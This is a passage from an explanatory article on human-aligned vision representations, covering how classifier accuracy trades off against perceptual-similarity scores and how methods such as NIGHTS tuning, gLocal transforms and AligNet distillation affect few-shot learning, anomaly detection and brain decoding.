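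Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers on ImageNet pictures shrunk to the size of the patches, which makes accuracy much lower than usual. With default settings, ResNet-18 reached 52.0% accuracy and a Perceptual Score of 68.5, while the newer EfficientNet-B5 reached 66.3% and 67.2. None of the modern networks matched AlexNet's score. Removing layers from the ResNets raised the score to a peak of 69.1 at six layers, and removing more lowered both accuracy and score. At accuracies above this peak, the correlation between accuracy and score was −0.84. ResNet-3 and ResNet-200, on opposite sides of the peak, had similar scores although their accuracies differed by 45 points.

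The researchers then took five architectures and changed one setting at a time. The study covers 722 networks in all, and the best scores came from those with 20% to 40% accuracy. The table gives the largest improvement from each kind of change. Weight decay is a penalty on large weights, central cropping means training on the middle of each picture instead of random parts, and early stopping means ending the training sooner.

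| Network | Default score | Narrower layers | Weight decay | Central cropping | Early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-6 | 69.1 | +0.4 | +0.3 | 0.0 | +0.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 68.2 | +0.4 | +0.7 | +0.7 | +1.5 |
| ResNet-200 | 67.6 | +0.2 | +1.3 | +1.2 | +1.9 |
| ViT-B/8 | 67.6 | +1.1 | +1.3 | +0.9 | +1.1 |
| ViT-L/4 | 67.9 | +0.4 | −0.1 | −1.1 | +0.5 |

These gains require a large loss of accuracy. ResNets reached their best Perceptual Scores within the first few epochs (passes through the training images), at an accuracy of 15% to 25%. A fully trained ResNet-200 reaches about 65%, so it would have to lose at least 40 points of accuracy to gain 1.9 points of Perceptual Score. For ResNet-200 and ViT-B/8, nearly every setting followed the same Pareto frontier, with a similar loss of accuracy for a given gain in score.

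The sweeps are better evidence of a trade-off than the comparison of 84 existing networks on ClickMe maps, because each sweep changed one thing in an otherwise identical network. The same pattern appears within a single ResNet training run, where accuracy jumps and the Perceptual Score drops each time the schedule cuts the learning rate. The default weight decay values gave the highest accuracy and the lowest score, and raising or lowering them reduced accuracy and increased the score.

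The two exceptions were dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and label smoothing, which trains the network on less confident labels. Each lowered both accuracy and the score, so making a classifier less accurate does not in itself make it more human-like.

The low accuracy doesn't matter to someone who only needs a similarity measure. An early-stopped ResNet-6 whose features were averaged over the whole patch scored 70.2 without being trained on any BAPPS judgements. This equals the best earlier result, which came from an AlexNet trained directly on those judgements.

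### Larger transformers and longer training

TID2013 tests the same agreement on larger images. It contains 25 photographs, each distorted in 24 ways at five strengths, and people rated how good each of the 3,000 distorted copies looked. The alignment score is the rank correlation between these ratings and the distances a network computes between each original and its copies. Kumar and colleagues found the same inverted U between accuracy and alignment, using ResNets trained at ordinary resolutions, so the small patches in BAPPS did not cause it.

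Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?*, tested ViTs on TID2013, using a public collection of more than 50,000 trained models. The models vary systematically in size, data and training method, so they could examine each factor separately. Larger models matched human judgements less closely. Raising the number of different training images from 1.3 million to 13 million made little difference when the total number of images seen stayed the same. Showing a model the same images more often lowered agreement, especially in the largest ViTs. Stronger data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) and regularisation (restrictions such as dropout) also lowered agreement.

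The paper attributes the effect of repeated exposure to overfitting, which means learning peculiarities of the training images. This is doubtful because regularisation, a standard remedy for overfitting, reduced agreement further. In Kumar and colleagues' sweeps, accuracy on unseen images was also still rising when the Perceptual Score began to fall. The ViT study measured distances only at the encoder's final output, where information about distortions is least useful for classification. That may exaggerate the decline but is unlikely to explain all of it. In ResNets of every depth, Kumar and colleagues found the best agreement in the third of four stages, and deeper networks were worse even there.

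CLIP learns from pairs of images and captions instead of category labels, and its agreement with people on distortions also peaks early in training. *Evolution of Low-Level and Texture Human-CLIP Alignment* (Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues, 2025) follows one CLIP model from random weights to epoch 65. At each epoch, the researchers measured the TID2013 correlation and the accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. They also measured texture bias, the share of cue-conflict images for which CLIP preferred a caption naming the texture over one naming the shape, and noise sensitivity, the share of its accuracy that CLIP lost when the images contained random noise.

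As CLIP trained, its accuracy rose throughout, while its texture bias, noise sensitivity and agreement with human judgments of distortion on TID2013 peaked early and then declined. Agreement had a correlation of −0.80 with accuracy, 0.85 with texture bias and 0.84 with noise sensitivity. Later in training, CLIP therefore judged distortions less like humans do, although it withstood noise better and moved closer to the human preference for shape.

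The researchers suggest a common cause, which is that CLIP first learns textures and other local detail and later moves to more abstract features. The correlations are weak evidence for this because they come from successive checkpoints of a single model, and any two quantities that rise or fall steadily during training will correlate strongly whether or not they share a cause.

### Is indifference to distortions a defect?

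One explanation is that falling agreement with people is a by-product of learning to classify well. Training rewards a classifier for giving sharp and blurred versions of a dog photograph the same label, and gives it no reason to represent the difference between them. The CLIP results are consistent with this explanation, since robustness to noise rose as agreement fell. So is the effect of augmentation, which trains a network to give the same answer for altered copies of an image. When Kumar and colleagues added random noise to the training images, the Perceptual Score on the distortion part of BAPPS fell sharply.

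People recognise the dog in a blurred photograph and still notice the blur. To give the blurred and sharp photographs the same label, a model only has to ignore the blur at the last step of its computation, and earlier layers could keep information about it.

A uniform loss of sensitivity does not lower the Perceptual Score. Suppose a network places a blurred copy of an image at a distance of 0.4 from the original and a copy with altered colour at 0.2, and people agree that the second is closer. If training halves both distances, to 0.2 and 0.1, the network still agrees with people. Its choice changes only if it loses more sensitivity to blur than to colour, for example if the distances fall to 0.1 and 0.15. A lower score means that the network weights the distortions differently from people, though it may still be quite sensitive to them.

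Kumar and colleagues' own test supports the same conclusion. For cases in which all raters agreed, they compared the average distance to the farther copy with the average distance to the nearer one. In ResNet-200, the gap between these averages stayed roughly constant during training while the Perceptual Score fell. They also trained a linear layer on BAPPS judgements to reweight the features of trained networks. This narrowed the lead of ResNet-6 over ResNet-200 from 1.5 points to 0.8, so about half of the difference was due to how the features were weighted.

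Kumar and Cubuk (2022), in *Do Modern ImageNet Classifiers Accurately Predict Perceptual Similarity?*, could not fully explain why agreement with human perceptual similarity rises and then falls as accuracy increases. Comparing whole patches instead of individual positions raised the similarity scores, but the inverted U remained. Training on fewer categories narrowed the gap between two ResNets without closing it. Reliance on fine detail did not explain the decline, because the networks with better similarity scores relied on it more.

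The decline in agreement is clearly a defect in a network used to measure image quality, but none of these studies shows that it causes a classifier to make mistakes.

### Tuning on judgements about layout and pose

Researchers can also train a network directly on human similarity judgements instead of changing how it learns to classify. The NIGHTS dataset was made for this purpose and covers larger differences between images than BAPPS does. It has 20,000 triplets of computer-generated images, each with a reference and two variations that show roughly the same content but differ in pose, layout, shape, colour or number of objects. For each triplet, six to ten people chose the variation more similar to the reference, and the dataset keeps only triplets on which they all agreed. In 2023, Fu and colleagues used NIGHTS to build DreamSim, a similarity measure that combines the features of three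 foundation models.

Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?*, asked whether the same tuning makes models more useful for other work. They tuned DINO, DINOv2, CLIP, OpenCLIP (an open version of CLIP), SynCLR (which learned from generated images) and DreamSim's three-model ensemble. They used low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. For each triplet, the loss is

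L = max(0, 0.05 − s(d₀ − d₁))

where d₀ and d₁ are the model's distances from the reference to the two variations, and s is 1 if people chose the second variation and −1 if they chose the first. If people chose the second and the distances are 0.30 and 0.28, the loss is 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03. Once the chosen variation is closer by 0.05, the loss is zero and the triplet no longer affects training. The model has to learn the right order, with a small margin, and is otherwise free to keep its old distances.

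The table shows some of the results for four of the models, before and after tuning. For counting, lower numbers are better.

| Test | DINO | DINOv2 | CLIP | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the same garment (%) | 8.0 → 11.7 | 6.0 → 9.0 | 4.6 → 8.6 | 14.9 → 16.9 |
| Counting objects (mean error) | 1.25 → 1.08 | 1.18 → 0.84 | 1.09 → 0.81 | 0.97 → 0.80 |
| Locating a simple shape (%) | 63.8 → 81.5 | 59.7 → 79.2 | 67.6 → 80.2 | 63.3 → 84.9 |
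| Naming pet breeds (%) | 93.1 → 91.0 | 95.9 → 89.7 | 87.6 → 85.5 | 90.4 → 83.7 |
| Naming scenes (%) | 74.8 → 69.7 | 81.9 → 77.0 | 80.6 → 78.1 | 82.3 → 76.6 |

After tuning, all six models were better at retrieving matching clothes, and counting improved in 35 of 36 comparisons. The tuned models were also better at finding labelled examples to show a vision-language model, which then classified new images more accurately.

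For segmentation (assigning each part of an image to an object) and depth estimation, Sundaram and colleagues tested only DINO and DINOv2, applying the same loss to features that included the average of the patch representations. Segmentation improved on 16 of 20 measures and depth estimation on 27 of 36. DINO improved on every segmentation measure and 17 of 18 depth measures, while DINOv2 improved on only 10 of 18 depth measures. DINOv2's segmentation declines were all on datasets related to its original training, where it may have had more performance to lose.

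Accuracy in classifying ordinary photographs mostly fell, dropping in 35 of 42 comparisons across seven datasets. On textures, flowers, pets, scenes and CIFAR-100, it fell for all six models, by about three or four points on average. Sundaram and colleagues suggest a plausible reason: images that look alike may belong to different categories. Two dogs of different breeds in the same pose count as similar by the standard of NIGHTS, but a breed classifier has to separate them.

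Tuning may have improved the counting results by making the number of objects more prominent in the representation, without adding information about it. The errors in the table come from a nearest-neighbour test, which predicts the number of objects from the most similar training images, so it succeeds when number has a large influence on the model's distances. Sundaram and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the same dataset, and its accuracy fell in five of the six models. They point out that classification counts a near miss as completely wrong, which may explain part of the difference between the two tests.

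Repeating the tuning with three other datasets of equal size tested whether any extra training would have had the same effect. The datasets were BAPPS, odd-one-out judgements from THINGS, and ImageNet triplets with two images from one category and one from another, which need no similarity judgements. BAPPS and the ImageNet triplets changed counting and retrieval very little, and THINGS made them worse. NIGHTS was also the best of the four for segmentation and depth. On most of the classification datasets in this comparison, all of the tuned models did worse than the original.

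The benefit therefore depends on the kind of similarity people judged. The reverse also seems to hold, since Muttenthaler and colleagues found that tuning for similarity of meaning barely changed scores on BAPPS. The study that tuned models on NIGHTS images did not include a control with shuffled judgements. The SynCLR results make it unlikely that exposure to generated images explains the gains, because SynCLR had already learned from such images. The benefit also depends on the amount of tuning, since clothing retrieval improved quickly and then declined after about 1,000 training steps, though it stayed above its original level.

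### Starting from human judgements

In *Beginning with You*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used human similarity judgements at the start of training instead of the end. They trained the image half of a CLIP model from random weights on the NIGHTS judgements, then trained the whole model on 15 million captioned photographs. A comparison model had only the second stage. Without any training on ImageNet's labels, the model trained on human judgements reached 18.9% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 15.1% for the other model. It was also better on 23 of 29 datasets.

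Its accuracy rose from 18.7% to 26.7% on flowers and from 11.6% to 17.2% on pets, tasks on which performance fell in Sundaram and colleagues' experiment. The order of training could explain the difference. Training on the judgements last can blur distinctions that the model has already learned, whereas if they come first, later training on captions can restore any distinctions they removed. If so, the final model may have kept little of the human similarity structure, and the gain in accuracy would not show that accuracy and alignment rose together.

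The evidence is also preliminary. Both models are very weak classifiers, and a first stage that helps at 15% accuracy may not help a model with far more training. Hu and colleagues note that an unusual random seed can change ImageNet accuracy by several percentage points, yet they report no spread across seeds in their results table. The comparison model had no first stage, so some of the benefit could come from early exposure to the NIGHTS images rather than from the human choices. However, the first stage takes little compute, about 3 hours of GPU time compared with 3,800 for the second.

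### Judgements and brain activity as competing targets

Training a vision model on human similarity judgements can also make it more useful for decoding brain activity. In *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (Rajabi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), a network learned to match recordings of electrical brain activity (EEG) to the representations of a frozen image model, then identified which of 200 images a person had seen. Replacing DINOv2 with the version tuned on NIGHTS raised the network's success rate from 20.6% to 41.9%. Gains for the other models were smaller but consistent. Harmonized networks and models aligned with odd-one-out judgements helped less, perhaps because participants saw each image for only a tenth of a second and had little time to register more than shape, colour and orientation.

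Chong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Visual Brain Encoding Models with Individual Perceptual Similarity Judgments*, found a conflict when they tuned the brain model itself. A brain-encoding model predicts the response to an image in each voxel, a small volume of brain tissue in an fMRI scan. They had one model for each of eight people, trained on about 9,000 images that the person had viewed in the scanner. Each person had also arranged 100 images on a screen, with similar ones close together. They measured alignment as the rank correlation between the distances in this arrangement and the similarity of the model's predicted brain responses.

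A hundred images are too few for tuning, so Chong and colleagues used DreamSim to estimate the rest. They reweighted its 1,792 features to fit each person's arrangement, which raised its correlation with that person's judgements on held-out images from 0.245 to 0.314. They then tuned each encoder with the loss

L = 10 × (squared change in predicted responses) + 2 × (1 − r)

where r is the correlation between the encoder's similarities and DreamSim's. The first term keeps the encoder's predictions close to the original ones, and the second makes them follow the human judgements.

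| Encoder | Correlation with judgements | Average change in agreement | Average change in voxel accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.192 | – | – |
| Tuned on general DreamSim | 0.287 | +119% | −7.1% |
| Tuned on personalised DreamSim | 0.377 | +190% | −9.2% |

The average correlation rose by 96%, from 0.192 to 0.377, which is a smaller improvement than the 190% gain suggests. The 190% figure is the average of each person's percentage change, and people who start near zero have an outsized effect on it. For example, if one person's correlation rises from 0.05 to 0.25 and another's from 0.35 to 0.50, the average of their percentage gains is 221%, but their average correlation rises by only 88%. The trade-off also varied considerably among the eight participants, and some lost much more voxel accuracy than others.

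Personalised tuning had a second drawback. The original encoders reproduced which participants had similar patterns of brain activity, with a correlation of 0.84 across the 28 pairs of people. The correlation was still 0.77 after tuning on general DreamSim, but it was no longer significant after personalised tuning. The personalised encoders instead reflected which participants judged images alike, with a correlation of 0.51, a relation the original encoders had not shown.

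Some loss of voxel accuracy was almost inevitable, because the original encoders were trained only to predict voxels and nearly any change for another purpose would make those predictions worse. The similarity of a person's measured brain responses also had a correlation of only 0.146 with that person's judgements, although noise in the scans accounts for some of the gap. Even so, the personalised encoders agreed with people's judgements better than personalised DreamSim did (0.377 against 0.314), so training on brain activity had supplied information about perceived similarity that DreamSim lacked.

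## Aligning a representation with odd-one-out judgements by a linear transform

Tuning foundation models on judgements about layout and pose lowered their accuracy on most datasets of ordinary photographs. Judgements about meaning can lower accuracy far more, depending on how researchers fit a model to them. In *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) adjusted CLIP's representations to match people's odd-one-out choices. With their simplest method, two of three models lost about 20 points of accuracy at learning new categories from a few examples. Another method used the same human data and raised accuracy slightly above its original level. It reached almost the same alignment, which is the percentage of triplets on which the model and a person choose the same odd one out.

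### Predicting a person's choice

The human data come from *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023), which includes 4.70 million odd-one-out choices collected online from 12,340 people. They judged photographs of 1,854 objects, and their choices cover less than half a percent of the roughly 1.06 billion possible triplets. The noise ceiling between people is about 68%, while guessing gives 33%. When the same person saw a triplet twice, the two answers matched about 86% of the time, though some people may have remembered their first answer because only 16 to 20 other triplets came in between. Still, much of the disagreement between people probably reflects lasting individual differences, which a model of the average person cannot capture.

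To fit a model to these choices, Muttenthaler and colleagues need the probability that each pair in a triplet is the most similar one. For images a, b and c, the model gives the pair a and b the probability

P(a, b) = exp(S_ab) / [exp(S_ab) + exp(S_ac) + exp(S_bc)]

where S_ab is the similarity of a and b. Suppose the three similarities are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. Their exponentials are 2.23, 1.35 and 1.22, which add up to 4.80, so the closest pair gets a probability of 2.23 / 4.80, or about 0.46. The other two pairs get 0.28 and 0.25. The alignment loss is the average of −log P for the pairs that people left together. In this example it is 0.77 if people agreed that the closest pair belongs together, compared with 1.10 for a model that guesses.

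During fitting, the similarities are dot products, which grow with the size of the entries in the representation. If a transform doubles every entry, the similarities become 3.2, 1.2 and 0.8, and the probability of the closest pair rises to 0.82, although the predicted choice stays the same. Training can therefore lower the loss just by rescaling the whole representation, and a good penalty should allow such rescaling.

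### Three ways to fit the transform

A linear transform replaces each representation x with Wx + b, where W is a square matrix and b is a vector, so each new entry is a weighted sum of the old entries plus a constant. The transform leaves the network unchanged. It can stretch, shrink or mix features that the network already computes, but it cannot add information about the image.

Earlier studies had shown that such transforms raise alignment. Attarian, Roads and Mozer (2020), in *Transforming neural network visual representations to predict human judgments of similarity*, used them to raise the success rate in predicting people's choices between bird images from 72% to 89%. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, fitted a transform to THINGS and found that it also improved agreement with two datasets in which people had arranged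 other pictures on a screen by similarity. The 2023 paper examines how the transform affects a model's usefulness.

For the larger CLIP models, x has 768 entries, so W has almost 590,000, and the judgements used to fit them concern only 1,854 photographs. Many different matrices would fit these judgements about equally well, and the penalty on W largely determines which one training finds. The three transforms minimise the following quantities:

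- naive: L_align + λ ‖W‖²
- global: L_align + λ min_c ‖W − cI‖²
- gLocal: (1 − α) L_align + α L_local + λ min_c ‖W − cI‖²

L_align is the alignment loss, ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared entries of W, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. I is the identity matrix, which leaves a representation unchanged, and cI multiplies every entry by the number c.

The naive penalty pulls all of W towards zero, which prevents extreme values but also shrinks any feature that does not help to predict the human choices. The global penalty pulls W towards a transform that only rescales the original representation, so it tends to preserve features that are irrelevant to the choices.

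A representation with two entries shows how the naive and global penalties differ. One entry separates animals from tools, the other separates dog breeds, and the human choices lead W to multiply the animal entry by 3. The naive penalty is 9 if W erases the breed entry and 18 if W also multiplies it by 3, so training will erase the breed entry unless the choices depend on it. The global penalty is smallest when c is the average of the diagonal entries of W. It is then 4.5 if W erases the breed entry and 0 if W multiplies both entries by 3, so training will keep the breed entry unless the choices depend on losing it.

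Judgements on random triplets seldom depend on fine distinctions. If the 1,854 objects fell evenly into 20 broad categories, all three would come from the same category in only about one triplet in 400. In most of the others, people can decide by broad category. And since each object has one photograph, no triplet contains two pictures of the same kind of object. The data do contain some finer information, but the signal is weak compared with the one for broad categories. Hebart and colleagues found that increasing the number of choices from 1.46 to 4.70 million improved predictions of similarity within categories such as animals or vehicles on seven of eight datasets.

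The gLocal transform adds the local loss, which requires no human judgements. For each ImageNet image, this loss converts the similarities to other images into probabilities under both the original and the transformed representation, and penalises differences between the two sets of probabilities. A temperature setting controls how much more weight closer neighbours get. At a temperature of 0.1, an image with similarity 0.9 gets 7.4 times the weight of one with similarity 0.7, and at a temperature of 1 it gets only 1.2 times the weight. The local loss helps preserve the relations between actual photographs, whereas the identity penalty protects all directions of the representation equally, whether or not images differ along them.

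### What happens to neighbouring images

To measure the damage, Muttenthaler and colleagues found the nearest neighbour of each of 50,000 ImageNet validation images in a CLIP model's original representation and checked whether it was still the nearest after the transform. The naive transform kept the nearest neighbour for 12.2% of images, the global transform for 73.7% and gLocal for 76.3%. Most of the protection therefore comes from the identity penalty. The local loss adds only 2.6 percentage points, even though it was designed to preserve neighbours and trained on images from the same collection.

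All three transforms changed the broad layout of the representation in similar ways. The global and gLocal representations resemble the naive one along the ten directions in which images vary most, but are closer to the original along the remaining 758. The table shows the effect on some of the pairs of objects that the naive transform changed most. It gives cosine distances, where 0 means that two representations point in the same direction.

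| Pair | Original | Naive | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curry and scrambled egg | 0.303 | 0.005 | 0.401 |
| Otter and warthog | 0.305 | 0.006 | 0.382 |
| Cat and traffic light | 0.285 | 1.379 | 0.982 |
| Handcuff and sugar cube | 0.273 | 1.308 | 0.904 |

CLIP originally placed a cat and a traffic light closer together than an otter and a warthog. Both transforms correct this, but the naive one also puts the otter and the warthog at almost the same point. The naive transform seems to discard everything except meaning, whereas the original and gLocal representations remain sensitive to pose, colour and the number of objects.

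### Learning from few examples and detecting anomalies

Few-shot learning tests how well a representation supports a new task with little training data. Here, a linear classifier learned each category from five labelled images. In anomaly detection, the model is given images of one "normal" category and has to detect test images from outside it. Muttenthaler and colleagues scored each test image by its average distance to the five nearest normal images. They report the probability, in percent, that an anomaly gets a higher score than a normal image, so 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

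The next table gives averages for three CLIP models. RN50 is a convolutional network, and ViT-L is a larger transformer. WIT is OpenAI's collection of captioned images, and LAION-2B is a different collection of about two billion captioned images.

| Model and measure | Original | Naive | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| RN50 (WIT): alignment (%) | 52.8 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| RN50 (WIT): few-shot accuracy (%) | 53.1 | 41.2 | 55.0 |
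| RN50 (WIT): anomaly detection | 89.7 | 90.8 | 91.5 |
| ViT-L (WIT): alignment (%) | 46.7 | 60.1 | 60.1 |
| ViT-L (WIT): few-shot accuracy (%) | 67.7 | 47.6 | 69.9 |
| ViT-L (WIT): anomaly detection | 90.2 | 92.8 | 95.2 |
| ViT-L (LAION-2B): alignment (%) | 47.5 | 60.5 | 60.4 |
| ViT-L (LAION-2B): few-shot accuracy (%) | 71.1 | 50.7 | 72.3 |
| ViT-L (LAION-2B): anomaly detection | 94.8 | 93.1 | 96.7 |

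The naive transform lowered few-shot accuracy in all three models, by 12 to 20 points. It worsened anomaly detection only in the LAION-2B model and improved it in the other two, so the paper's statement that naive alignment harms performance is too general. Many of the anomalies belong to a different broad category from the normal images, and coarse information is often enough to detect those.

The naive transform could have caused the large drop in few-shot accuracy by shrinking useful features without erasing them completely. A linear classifier could compensate by giving these features very large weights if it had unlimited labelled images, but it cannot do this reliably with five images per category and a penalty on large weights.

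The gains from gLocal depend on the dataset and the network. Entity-13 sorts ImageNet categories into 13 broad classes and tests the classifier on subcategories absent from its training data, such as new kinds of animal. Entity-30 does the same with 30 classes. The coarse version of CIFAR-100 merges its 100 categories into 20. SUN397 contains scenes and DTD contains textures. The table shows few-shot accuracy in percent, before and after gLocal, for the three CLIP models and two networks trained only on ImageNet.

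| Dataset | CLIP RN50 (WIT) | CLIP ViT-L (WIT) | CLIP ViT-L (LAION-2B) | ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | VGG16 (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 64.0 → 68.0 | 65.3 → 71.9 | 66.0 → 71.2 | 49.3 → 59.2 | 51.8 → 56.5 |
| Entity-30 | 57.9 → 59.8 | 66.9 → 70.0 | 65.6 → 67.9 | 50.2 → 54.1 | 44.7 → 46.0 |
| CIFAR-100, coarse | 44.3 → 47.4 | 67.0 → 68.5 | 72.4 → 73.5 | 51.0 → 49.5 | 39.1 → 37.0 |
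| CIFAR-100 | 38.8 → 39.6 | 72.2 → 73.0 | 79.0 → 78.5 | 48.0 → 44.8 | 34.5 → 28.1 |
| SUN397 | 57.2 → 58.8 | 69.9 → 71.1 | 71.6 → 72.6 | 47.2 → 44.3 | 37.1 → 29.9 |
| DTD | 54.3 → 55.0 | 62.8 → 63.3 | 69.5 → 68.4 | 54.0 → 51.5 | 45.4 → 38.0 |

The average gain across four CLIP models, the fourth trained on a smaller LAION collection of 400 million images, was 4.9 points on Entity-13 and 2.6 on Entity-30, but only 0.1 on CIFAR-100. On the texture dataset DTD, the models lost an average of 0.3 points. Both LAION models became slightly worse on CIFAR-100 and DTD. One would expect this pattern if the human data mainly improve the arrangement of broad categories.

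Part of the benefit also disappears with Tip-Adapter, a stronger few-shot method that classifies an image by combining its similarity to written category names with its similarity to stored examples. With Tip-Adapter, gLocal raised the accuracy of the ViT-L trained on WIT on all six datasets, but lowered the LAION-400M model's accuracy on all six, by up to 3.7 points.

In anomaly detection, gLocal improved 35 of 40 results for the four CLIP models. The ViT-L trained on WIT gained the most, rising from 73.7 to 87.1 on a version of CIFAR-100 where the normal test images came from different subcategories than the training images. Four of the five declines were for the LAION-400M model, all under half a point.

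### Does the benefit come from the human choices?

The benefit of the gLocal transform depends on the content of the human choices. To test whether it came simply from extra fitting on new images, Muttenthaler and colleagues replaced each human choice with a random pick from the two objects that the person had not chosen, and fitted gLocal again. The resulting representations did slightly worse than the original ones for all the CLIP models, and much worse than those fitted to the real choices.

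This control does not show that the information must come from people's similarity judgements. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) reports on small networks trained to sort ImageNet photographs into only 2 to 64 broad classes. These classes came from the representations of existing networks or from raw pixels, without using similarity judgements. The coarsely trained networks matched the similarities in THINGS better than a broad set of pretrained models, many of which had learned from far more data. A model can evidently do well on this measure with little information about fine distinctions, which helps explain how the naive transform could discard so many of them yet reach the highest alignment.

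### How much of the trade-off remains

gLocal loses very little alignment compared with the naive transform. It scored less than 0.1 points lower on held-out THINGS objects in all three models. On three other datasets of human similarity judgements, the largest drop in correlation was from 0.689 to 0.660, and in one case the correlation rose.

The mixing weight α sets the balance between matching human choices and preserving neighbours. Muttenthaler and colleagues tried values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. For both CLIP models trained on WIT, alignment on held-out objects was highest at 0.1 and second highest at 0.25. A little preservation seems to help alignment, since 0.05 would have been best if preservation always reduced it. This is probably because preservation stops W from fitting peculiarities of the training objects. At larger weights, the two aims conflict. A weight of 1 ignores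 the human choices, and performance on the other tasks did not improve there either. The two losses have different scales, so the best value of 0.1 does not mean that neighbours matter a tenth as much as human choices. Muttenthaler and colleagues selected α for alignment alone, so a different value might improve few-shot accuracy but reduce alignment somewhat.

Most of the conflict disappears even without the local loss. The global transform was at most 0.6 points behind gLocal in average few-shot accuracy across the four CLIP models, and it was slightly better at anomaly detection in two of them. Using a penalty that pulls W towards the identity instead of zero was thus enough to turn a loss of up to 20 points into a small gain, so the original trade-off was mostly a result of how the researchers had fitted the data.

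That conclusion applies only to alignment up to about 60%, compared with a noise ceiling of about 68%. In 2022, Muttenthaler and colleagues found that all their models trained on captions or very large image collections reached between 60% and 61.5% after a linear transform, although the captioned datasets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images. Higher alignment may require changing the network itself, as in AligNet, a later method from Muttenthaler and colleagues that fine-tunes whole models.

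### Networks other than CLIP

gLocal mostly harmed networks trained only on ImageNet. All four networks tested (AlexNet, VGG16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50) improved on Entity-13 but became worse, by up to 7.4 points, on SUN397, DTD and both versions of CIFAR-100. The main text of the 2023 paper understates this by describing it as almost no impact. Anomaly detection declined in 35 of 36 comparisons.

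Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect that the transform works only if a network already represents the concepts by which people organise objects, since a linear transform cannot create them. The earlier study supports this, as models trained on captions matched human choices better than ImageNet models after fitting, especially for sports-related objects. A very large ViT trained on about three billion labelled images did as well as the caption models, so varied training data may matter more than captions. Architecture is an unlikely explanation, because CLIP RN50 is also a convolutional network and benefited.

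There is less evidence for newer networks that learn without captions. ViCCo Group's software toolbox documentation, *Aligning neural network representations with human similarity judgments*, lists a ready-made gLocal transform for DINOv2 but gives no evidence that it improves other tasks. Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, fitted linear transforms with a similar penalty for departing from the identity to DINOv2, a supervised ViT and SigLIP, which learns from captions. The transforms raised agreement with people's odd-one-out choices in all three models.

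Their experiment also shows a limit of any fixed transform. A model with fixed distances, shown a dog, a canoe and a cart pulled by a horse, chose the dog as the odd one out because the other two are vehicles. People who saw the same images alongside a picture of a deer chose the canoe. Born and colleagues let the context image change how much each feature counts, which raised accuracy by up to 15% over the fixed transform. In principle, such a model could ignore fine distinctions in one context and use them in another. The study measured only agreement with human choices, so it does not establish whether few-shot learning would benefit.

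## Distilling human similarity structure into foundation models

Linear transforms of existing representations level off at about 61% agreement with people's odd-one-out choices, and they mostly harmed networks trained only on ImageNet. In AligNet, published in *Nature* in 2025, Muttenthaler and colleagues instead changed the networks' own weights by fine-tuning several vision models on ten million simulated human judgements. They report gains in agreement with people's odd-one-out choices, in learning from few examples and in robustness. This is the strongest claim so far that these properties can improve together, and Google DeepMind (2025) presented the work as a step towards more trustworthy AI.

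### From human choices to simulated ones

The THINGS judgements cover so few photographs that a whole network can easily overfit them. When Muttenthaler and colleagues fine-tuned two networks directly on these judgements, accuracy on ImageNet with one labelled example per category almost always fell. Even on THINGS, the networks' agreement with people was lower than AligNet's. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore used the human choices only to adjust a teacher network, which then labelled a much larger set of images for the student networks.

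The teacher is a large version of SigLIP. Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted a linear transform to it with a penalty for departing from a simple rescaling, much as in the global transform, but they changed the target to reflect how much people would agree on each choice. A single recorded choice does not show this, so they estimated it with VICE, a statistical model that gives each object a mean and a variance on each of a set of dimensions. They drew 50 random samples from these distributions and averaged the predicted choices to get a probability for each pair in a triplet. If VICE estimates that people would split 60%, 30% and 10%, the teacher learns those proportions instead of one correct answer. The transform raised the teacher's agreement with people on THINGS from 44.2% to 61.7%, and the paper puts the noise ceiling at 66.7%.

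Next, they sorted the ImageNet training images into 500 clusters according to the teacher's adjusted representations. Each new triplet contains two images from one cluster and one from another. The teacher's similarities for the three pairs, converted to probabilities, serve as soft labels. The students then minimise

L = average of Σ p log(p / q) + λ ‖θ − θ₀‖²

where p is the teacher's probability for a pair, q is the student's, θ is the student's weights and θ₀ is the weights it started with.

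Suppose the teacher gives the three pairs probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A student that gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.18 on this triplet, even though its top two pairs are tied. A student that gives 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 ranks the same pair first as the teacher but has a loss of 0.59, because it is far too confident. The students therefore learn how clear each choice is as well as which choice to make. The last term keeps the weights near their starting values, so that fine-tuning preserves other things the network has learned.

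### Alignment at three levels of abstraction

Muttenthaler and colleagues collected a dataset called Levels to test the students on new judgements. Each of 473 people judged 330 triplets of ImageNet images, and five people saw each triplet. Coarse-grained triplets show three different categories, and fine-grained triplets show three images from the same category. Class-boundary triplets show two images from one category and one from another. People found the class-boundary triplets easiest, with a median response time of 2.0 seconds, compared with 3.1 for fine-grained and 3.3 for coarse-grained triplets.

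The table shows percentage agreement with the majority choice before and after fine-tuning. The three ViTs are supervised ImageNet classifiers of increasing size. DINOv1 is the self-supervised predecessor of DINOv2, and CapPa learned by captioning images.

| Model | Coarse-grained | Fine-grained | Class-boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 40.1 → 67.1 | 51.3 → 58.9 | 92.2 → 93.8 |
| ViT-B | 36.1 → 67.7 | 46.0 → 60.0 | 88.7 → 94.0 |
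| ViT-L | 35.5 → 68.6 | 40.8 → 59.5 | 93.7 → 94.2 |
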